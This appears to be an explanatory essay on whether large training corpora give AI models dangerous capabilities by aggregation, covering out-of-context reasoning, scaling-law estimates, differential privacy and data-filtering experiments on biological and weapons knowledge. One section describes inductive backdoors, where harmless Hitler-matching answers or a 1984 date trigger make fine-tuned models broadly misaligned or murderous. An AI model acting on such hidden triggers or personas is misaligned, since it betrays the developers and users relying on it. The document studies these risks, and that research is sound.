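Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed in a model. A model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by training a small add-on at a single layer and leaving the rest unchanged. They then recorded what the add-on contributed at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

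The add-on's contributions nearly always pointed along the same line, whatever the text was about. Fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. The researchers confirmed this by training a steering vector from scratch without the add-on. For the hidden cities and functions, they added the vector only where the meaningless label appeared in the text, and the model could then answer questions about what the label stood for.

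One proposed explanation is that the model already has a representation of the concept, such as Tokyo, which it uses for many purposes, and that training finds a vector that pushes the label towards that representation. This would explain how a model trained only on distances can answer questions about food. Once it has learned that City 50337 is Paris, it can use everything it already knew about Paris.

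Some of their results fit this account poorly. If the vector turned the label into the city or function it stood for, it should resemble the difference between the model's representations of the label and of that city or function, but for functions the researchers found almost no resemblance. Repeating the training from different random starting points also produced quite different vectors. And when they fine-tuned all the layers at once, which is closer to ordinary practice, the model almost entirely failed the tests on cities and functions. No one knows whether the same thing happens in a much larger model, or during initial training on a whole corpus.

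If the account is roughly right, these experiments show only that the models could identify which of the things they already represented fitted the data. That could be harmful if the thing is the location of a person in hiding. The same process might not reveal a new method for making a weapon, because the model might have no existing representation of it.

### Harmless answers that add up to a character

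Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a model can also infer a character from scattered examples and start to play it. They wrote 90 answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless and did not identify Hitler on its own. A model fine-tuned on the collection took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it acted on aims its developers would reject.

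Sweeney did the same kind of linking with birth dates and ZIP codes. Millions of people like Wagner, but only one well-known person fits all 90 answers, and the model identified him during training without anyone listing the candidates. In another of their experiments, the training data gave the model the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt set the year to 1984, the year the first film came out, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot, even though those goals appeared nowhere in the training data. Evans's short guide to the field, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), lists both experiments, along with the hidden cities, as examples of inductive out-of-context reasoning.

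The Hitler dataset is closer than the cities dataset to what officials worry about, because a reviewer who judged its answers one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that datasets that pass safety screening can still make a model misaligned. But the Hitler data gave the model a dangerous character, not a dangerous capability. It changed how the model behaved without adding to its knowledge, since the model must already have known who Hitler was and what he believed.

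A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that the model inferred anything. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the open Chinese model Qwen2.5-32B on about a hundred examples each. One copy was trained to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

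Both copies changed their political answers, sometimes drastically. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned copies occasionally answered 1. But the two copies changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to left or right, so the difference between South and coast is very unlikely to have been the cause. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, or may have become less coherent. One explained its support for abortion with the words "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Without the second dataset for comparison, the changes in the Southern copy's answers could easily have been mistaken for an inference about the South.

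### Combining facts that the data does state

Some dangerous conclusions would follow from combining two or three plain statements in different documents, without averaging hundreds of weak hints. Evans counts this combining as out-of-context reasoning too, provided the model gives the conclusion without writing out the steps. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers Camilo José Cela has presumably combined two separate facts, since few documents would mention them together.

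Early results were weak. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a model to refuse medical questions, but also trained it on statements saying it should answer questions about certain parts of the body. The statements had a small but measurable effect, roughly enough to raise the chance of an answer from 1% to 3%. In a separate test on models with 330 million to 175 billion parameters, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little with model size.

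In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked GPT-4o its name.

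GPT-4o reliably recognised only Pangolin. After examples of Axolotl's style, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than it had been with no examples. It described the behaviour correctly more often than it named the chatbot, so it seems to have detected the pattern but failed to connect it with the stored description. In a second experiment, training GPT-4o on the description of Axolotl made it learn the vowel habit more readily in later training, so documents that only describe a behaviour can apparently make it easier to teach.

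Combining facts in a chain has been even harder for models in controlled tests. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The models answered questions about single facts, such as who a person's friend was or when that friend was born, with up to 97% accuracy, but were right about 1% of the time when asked for the birthday of a person's friend.

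Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people who had appeared in such text. For everyone else, its accuracy stayed at 1 or 2%, whatever the mixture. The model had apparently learned combinations of facts about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

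Large commercial models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% when each question was followed by a string of meaningless numbers, which gave it more room to compute. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly and instead discarded answers that contained any, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

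These results may differ from Karmim and colleagues' because of size, or because real people and elements appear in many different combinations in a natural corpus. Karmim and colleagues say they cannot determine from their invented biographies whether such overlap is enough to teach a model to combine facts.

The limit on silent reasoning offers less protection than it seems to, because a user can let the model reason in writing before it answers. If the model can recall both facts, it can write them down and draw the conclusion. Meinke and Evans point out that a developer can at least monitor this written reasoning. Writing helps much less when the evidence is spread over hundreds of weak examples. To estimate a coin's bias in writing, a model would have to recall around 122 separate flips, so it can probably infer a latent fact of that kind only during training.

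### Indirect evidence in ordinary text

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on data that the researchers had written for the purpose. The best evidence from initial training on natural text concerns grammar, which is easy to test and harmless. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every example of a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a modest corpus. Models trained on the rest still learned it, with the help of related constructions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes similar experiments on a wide range of constructions, in which small models also generalised well without direct examples.

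Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, set out to find the sentences that make this possible. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical rules. One rule decides whether "Most adults who left Victoria noticed" should continue with "themselves" or "herself". For each rule, the researchers:

1. estimated how much each training sentence had pushed the model towards the correct choices;
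2. discarded the sentences that directly illustrated the rule;
3. took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus;
4. trained a new model from scratch without those sentences, and another without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did, for every rule and every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one rule typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points. For the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of those examples lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did, though in most cases many direct examples remained.

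This design meets the standard set by the argument's first premise, because the researchers trained models with and without the data, then compared them on a task that none of the removed sentences directly illustrated. It also used natural text, with no labels to show which sentences belonged together. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and grammar is an unusually favourable case, because nearly every English sentence has some bearing on how English works, whereas few documents have any bearing on how to make a particular toxin. The largest drops in performance also tended to come from rules that the models had barely learned in the first place.

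### From a city to a dangerous fact

A corpus can give a model a capability that no item in it conveys, so the first premise of the argument against reviewing single items is true as a claim about what is possible. The parity formulas are the clearest case, because a single example may carry no information about a variable whose value the model later learns. In Coins, even a handful of examples would not have been enough.

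A complex dangerous fact in a natural corpus would be much harder to infer than any of these. Every statement about Paris used the label City 50337, which connected the statements the way a shared field links two databases. In real documents, writers use different names for the same thing or leave it unnamed, and when Treutlein and colleagues removed the labels from their functions, the models did poorly. Their datasets also contained nothing irrelevant. The researchers expected the irrelevant material in a real corpus to make inference harder, although they thought the corpus's variety might help.

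A model has more chances to make an error when a task requires more inferences. Naming a city takes one correct answer, while a laboratory procedure may need ten. If a model inferred each step independently with the 56% success rate that GPT-3.5 achieved on cities, it would get all ten right about 0.3% of the time. At 95% per step, it would get them all right about 60% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an expert could correct some of the mistakes. But they show how quickly the risk could change if models became more reliable at inferring each step.

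The judgement that models were unlikely to make dangerous inferences of this kind was made in 2024 about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Greenblatt's results show that later models are far better at combining facts they already know without writing out their reasoning, which is a reason to repeat the older experiments on these models. The results are weak evidence about inferring a fact from scattered hints, a different ability that may not have improved at the same rate.

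An official who knows a secret can fine-tune a model on documents due for release and ask it about the secret, as the researchers did with Paris, to check whether the documents would reveal it. This check fails for a fact that nobody in the office has worked out, because nobody would know what to ask.

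## Why one record adds almost nothing and the whole corpus adds a capability

In the experiments with coins and hidden cities, researchers chose a fact in advance and knew which examples bore on it. Nobody could list the relevant examples for most of what a large model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the intelligence of current AI as coming from one fairly simple process, training a predictor on a very large corpus, which more specialised techniques mostly harness. If he is right, it matters how much of the result depends on any one document, and a formula from 2022 gives a rough estimate.

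### The value of an average document

Developers track training with a number called the loss. They give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, so a better predictor has a lower loss. At a loss of 2, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

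Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. Removing documents changes only B/D^β.

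The published values were B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, D^β is about 2,291, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,291 ≈ 0.179. Dropping an average document of 1,000 tokens raises the loss by about

0.28 × 0.179 × 1,000/10¹² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

Dropping half the corpus multiplies the penalty by 2^0.28 ≈ 1.21, which raises the loss by about 0.04. The model would give the correct token a probability about 4% lower. No experiment could detect the effect of a single document, since two training runs on the same documents in a different order would differ by far more.

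Adding up the effects of removing single documents also underestimates the effect of removing many. Half the corpus is 500 million documents, and 500 million times 5 × 10⁻¹¹ is only 0.025. For removing 99% of the corpus, the sum is 0.05, while the formula gives 0.47. This is because other documents teach nearly everything that a missing one would have taught when the rest of the corpus is present, but each document matters more as fewer remain. In this respect, an average document is more like one of the Atomic Energy Commission's shipping records than a puzzle piece or one of the parity formulas. Withholding any one of the shipping records would have protected nothing, whereas a puzzle piece or parity formula is useful only together with the others.

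The fit behind these numbers contained mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed. The corrected values are B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, dropping one document from a trillion tokens raises the loss by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and dropping half the corpus raises it by about 0.025.

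Even a rise of 0.025 would be hard to offset. By the corrected formula, a developer who lost half of a trillion-token corpus would have to make a 70-billion-weight model about 2.8 times larger to compensate.

Even the corrected figures are rough, because the standard error of B is more than half its value and a trillion tokens is twice the largest corpus in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to larger training runs. But under both fits, the effect of half the corpus is close to 800 million times the effect of one document.

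### A guarantee about any single record

The scaling formula describes an average document, and a particular document may be far from average. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a stricter idea that limits the influence of every record, however unusual. It relies on adding randomness to training, so that the same data can produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, and let X and X′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

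P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be all the models that correctly answer a question about a certain patient. If ε is 0.1, including her record can raise the chance of getting such a model by only about a tenth, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.11. δ is the small amount by which the chance can exceed that limit. The guarantee is stronger when ε and δ are smaller.

To do this, a developer limits how much any one record can change the weights in one update, adds up the changes from a large batch of records, and then adds random noise. The noise is large enough to hide the effect of one record, but not the combined effect of thousands of records that change the weights in the same direction.

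The definition makes that second effect exact. If two datasets differ in two records, one can be turned into the other in two steps, changing one record each time. Each step can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so the two together can multiply it by up to e^2ε. For k records the factor is e^kε, so a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k. The allowance δ also grows, to δ(e^kε − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

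A model can therefore be provably insensitive to every individual record and still learn a pattern that many records share. A hospital might use differential privacy to train a model on 100,000 patients, a fifth of whom developed a rash after taking a certain drug. The model can learn about the rash whether or not any particular patient is in the data. Differential privacy is meant to allow this, because a model that learned nothing from the patients would be useless to the hospital. But it doesn't protect against a model learning a general pattern that is dangerous.

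Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) put this into practice in *VaultGemma*, training a language model with a billion weights from scratch on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update combined about 518,000 sequences. In any given direction, the noise was typically about 0.6 times the largest contribution one sequence could make. If 1% of the sequences in a batch supported the same pattern, their combined contribution could be thousands of times larger than the noise.

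An ε of 2 means that a single sequence can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus a tiny added allowance, δ. By the group rule, the factor for ten sequences is about 485 million. At thirteen sequences, the allowance exceeds 1 and the inequality no longer rules anything out. A more careful calculation for groups might give a tighter limit, but information spread over thousands of sequences is well outside the guarantee.

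The team tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, showed some. VaultGemma had still learned a good deal, as it correctly answered 52% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%.

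The model trained with the privacy guarantee lagged further behind on trivia questions than on the science questions. It scored 11% on trivia, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without the guarantee. Gemma 3 scored 71% on the science questions. The two models differ in other ways, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. But the pattern makes sense if relatively few documents mention a typical piece of trivia, while many cover elementary science.

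*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. A privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and under stricter privacy settings the models failed to learn even the most frequent facts tested. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics from after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims in its writing about those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning with ε = 8, the share was 31.6%.

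The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. The VaultGemma Team counted repeated sequences as separate records, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a document that fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the group rule gives an ε of 14 rather than 2.

Removing exact copies would not fully solve this problem. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) describes research led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who also led the study of phone locations. His team found that models memorise information by piecing together similar but not identical passages. A copy with 10% of its text changed still had 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy on memorisation. In real training datasets, sequences with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 near-copies, which standard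 filters miss. A reviewer who treated each near-copy as a separate harmless item would count the same information more than 20,000 times.

### Protein shapes and toxic molecules

Two scientific models show more concretely what a collection of public records can add.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years. Biologists have usually done this because they were interested in that particular protein, and since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the archive to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest using proteins whose shapes had not yet been published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

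In 2020, DeepMind put the number of training structures at about 170,000. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, gives approximately 200,000. No single entry in the archive shows how to predict the shape of a different protein. The model learned to do that by training on the entries together, along with large databases of sequences for proteins whose shapes were unknown.

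Scientists had most of the archive for years before anyone built a model this good, so DeepMind's methods were essential too. The archive's 200,000 entries are few compared with the billion documents in a trillion-token corpus, but they were valuable because biologists had measured each one carefully and recorded them all in a standard form. The National Academies report describes such data as exceptional in biology. It also describes the availability of good data as a possible leading indicator of a new capability, and the shortage of suitable data on viruses as one reason some dangerous capabilities have not appeared.

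AlphaFold mainly benefits medicine, but *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an alarming capability. The researchers worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes new molecules as possible drugs. The software had learned from public data and normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers had it seek toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

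Scientists publish toxicity measurements to keep people safe, and a drug company needs a model that can recognise poisons to avoid them. Someone looking for a poison can use the same knowledge. A reviewer checking the measurements one by one would mostly have seen ordinary safety research.

The list of candidate molecules was still a long way from a weapon. The researchers did not make or test any of them, and predictions about unfamiliar molecules could be wrong. Producing a toxic substance also takes materials, equipment and skill. The researchers did not train a second model without the toxicity data, so the result illustrates the argument's first premise but is not a controlled test of it.

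### Documents that are not average

The grammar experiments showed that documents are not interchangeable, although the scaling calculation treats them as if they were. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared public corpora and model designs from 2019 to 2025 by training small models on different combinations. The newer corpora cut the computing needed to reach the same test score by a factor of 12, while the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Larger collections of web pages and better filtering both helped improve the corpora. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb a lot of mediocre text.

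A memorised document can also matter a great deal for one question and hardly at all for others. Suppose the model has memorised a password that appears on only one page of the corpus. Deleting that page would remove the password from the model but hardly change the average loss. The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ therefore can't show that a document is safe to include, and it doesn't justify skipping item-by-item review for documents that are dangerous on their own.

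The average loss is just as poor a guide to a specialised skill. Suppose that one token in a million concerns some dangerous subject, and a model gets worse at that subject, so its loss on those tokens rises by 2. Its average loss rises by only 0.000002, about a twenty-thousandth of the effect of dropping half the corpus. A developer watching the average would not notice. The formula shows that general skill at prediction is spread thinly over a corpus. It is reasonable to suspect that some dangerous skills are too, but the formula can't establish that for any of them.

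The same mismatch appears in real models. When Ramesh and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia science articles, the privately fine-tuned models often had lower loss, but the ordinary model made more accurate statements.

The loss also leaves out whatever a model gains after its initial training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after initial training, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure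 of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extends the comparison from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart with little difference in loss. Finding out whether a corpus has given a model a dangerous skill requires testing for that skill.

### The same data with better training

VaultGemma shows how much the value of a corpus depends on the training method. Google trained it with strict privacy protections on the same 13 trillion tokens it had used for Gemma 2 27B, a much stronger model. VaultGemma's scores were closer to those of GPT-2, a 2019 model of similar size. According to Patel and Han, most of GPT-2's training data resembled a public corpus of only about 9 billion tokens. Google therefore used over a thousand times as much text to get a broadly similar result.

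Training methods can raise or lower how much a model learns from the same data. In the corrected scaling formula, halving the corpus multiplies the data penalty by 1.29. A new training method that cut this penalty by 22% would cancel that increase, so half a trillion tokens would train a model as well as a trillion had before. A dataset that was too small to teach a dangerous skill one year might be large enough a few years later, even if nobody had added a record to it.

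It is hard to tell from public evidence how quickly this is happening. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. They found that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

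Such a drop could come from more efficient use of data, more data, larger models or more computing, and the chart does not separate these causes because it plots loss against release date. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its initial training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a large increase in computing at nearly the same time. If so, some of the drop might reflect better use of each token, but those gains would have accumulated over two years and would not show a new, lasting rate of improvement. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but does not rule out, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample was small. Researchers would need to know how many tokens OpenAI used for each of the 13 models, or train models with old and new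 methods on the same corpus, to work out how much more a model now learns from the same documents.

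## What happens when dangerous data is left out of training

A developer can find out how much a capability depends on certain documents by training one model with them and another without them. Several teams have done this for dangerous subjects or harmless stand-ins. Their experiments test the strongest form of the aggregation claim, that a model trained on a large corpus would gain a dangerous capability even if developers removed every item that is dangerous on its own. If that were true, removing those items would have little effect on the capability.

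Small models in the grammar experiments learned rules from indirect evidence, which gives some reason to expect this, although far fewer documents are relevant to weapons than to grammar.

### How a filter chooses what to remove

Nobody can read a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use programs to decide what to leave out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology that could help with weapons in two stages:

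1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of the corpus passed this check, and the program kept those documents without further review.
2. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimated the probability that each remaining document contained the unwanted knowledge. The program removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

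The first stage takes little computing but flags many harmless documents, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in hospital leaflets and advice on cooking chicken. The second stage keeps many of these harmless documents from being discarded. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted documents but also more harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

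O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a final phase with more specialised material. Their stronger filter used the blocklist alone and removed everything it flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main corpus and 9.36% in the final phase. The weaker filter did the same to the main corpus but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. They trained the filtered models on a little of their data twice so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

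To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score well above chance on this test without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare them.

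On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent decline outside biology. Under the corrected scaling formula, removing a typical twelfth of such a corpus would raise the loss by only about 0.003. Removing this twelfth eliminated most of the knowledge of a whole subject that the tests could detect, so that knowledge must have been concentrated in documents that a keyword search could find.

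However, even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. The researchers had stopped training it once it scored 50% on the full test, barely better than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. The result shows that filtering can keep a modest model from learning a subject, which is easier than doing the same for a model that would otherwise reach expert level.

### What a filter for harmful documents left behind

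Anthropic's filtering was closer to item-by-item review. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They then added documents from a larger pool, so that each filtered model trained on the same number of examples as its unfiltered counterpart. Anthropic did not publish the share of documents it removed, and described the models only as medium-sized.

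Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

We would expect a remainder like this if the strong aggregation claim were true, but there are more ordinary explanations. The filter may have missed harmful documents, its threshold may have been too lenient, or the model may have used shortcuts like the one that favours long answers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the model really inferred the answers from documents that the filter correctly passed.

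Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can be good at recognising harmful documents and still be poor at choosing which ones to remove from training data. Of the six kinds of classifier they compared on artificial documents, the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An official who reviews documents one by one could have the same problem, and would not find out without training a model.

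### Removing medicine a few words at a time

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering still works as models grow. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and were too small to show any dangerous capability, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. One filter removed whole documents, and another replaced only the medical words and phrases in each document with a placeholder.

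A model trained on unfiltered text needed about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model. It needed less than a seven-thousandth to match the model trained on text with the medical words replaced. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because training never rewarded the second model for predicting a medical word. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest models trained with either filter did about as well as random guessing. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine. One filtered model answered an ordinary health question by saying that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

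The gap between the two filters suggests that models learn from medical fragments in documents about other things, although part of the gap may arise because the researchers set the two thresholds separately. Rathi and Radford give an older example. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained a stray phrase of French, and the model picked up some basic French. Someone sorting those documents by language would have kept them all, but a more careful reader could have found and removed the phrases because each was recognisably French. The hidden cities in *Connecting the Dots* are a different case, because no statement contained the answer.

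### Biological models trained without viruses

Filtering is simpler for biological models because databases usually record which organism a protein or genome came from, so developers can exclude a whole group of organisms without guessing from keywords.

The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins.

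The largest model in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every branch of life. The researchers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, so that the model would not help anyone design a dangerous human virus.

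The researchers compared Evo 2's predictions with laboratory measurements of mutations in proteins from human viruses, using 18 datasets, and found no correlation. For bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with the best models of its kind. When the researchers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were "effectively random". Its training data included the genomes of the organisms these viruses infect, and of viruses that infect bacteria, but this did not make up for the missing data.

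Nobody trained a second version of Evo 2 with the viruses included, so it is impossible to say how much ability the exclusion removed. A model that gives poor answers may also still have learned something relevant. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal activations still carried some information relevant to the excluded viruses.

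Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison with a different model, the widely used protein model ESM-2. They trained versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral data. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries. Their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

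Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. In models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed a twentieth of the data and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. The narrowest removed about a thousandth of the data and raised the loss by 0.102, nearly two-thirds as much. Predictions worsened mostly for the virus families that the researchers had removed, so data on the remaining families did little to make up for the missing data.

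Filtering reduced performance more in larger models, as it had in the medical experiments, because models trained on viral data improved faster as they got bigger. This counts against the strong aggregation claim, because if bigger models were inferring the missing information from harmless data, the filtered models should have been catching up.

The models trained without viral data still learned something about viruses. The researchers scored each model on how closely its ranking of mutations matched the ranking by measured effect, with 1 for a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral data and by 0.071 without it. The gain without viral data was therefore 36% as large, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. Some of that gain may have come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which the filter used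 in this comparison left in.

One family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss in ability, and exclusion made almost no difference for two others. Other data may have made up for the missing proteins from those two families, or the unfiltered model may never have learned much about them. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They measured how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, which is very different from measuring anyone's ability to cause harm.

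Later training on the missing data restored at least some of the lost ability in several of these models.

### What the remaining data can still supply

Excluding one type of viral data from training may achieve less if another type stays in. A sequence is the string of letters that makes up a gene or protein, while functional data records what that gene or protein does in an experiment. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* notes that databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few come with detailed functional measurements.

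In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose grades called Biosecurity Data Levels, on the assumption that functional data matters most for dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone, and that the grades would need revising if models could generalise far enough from such limited data.

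Natural selection makes such predictions possible. Variants that don't work tend to die out, so a large collection of surviving sequences indicates which changes a protein can tolerate, although no single sequence does. Evo 2 relies on this kind of aggregation throughout. Without any labels for what genes do, it learned to predict which human mutations cause disease.

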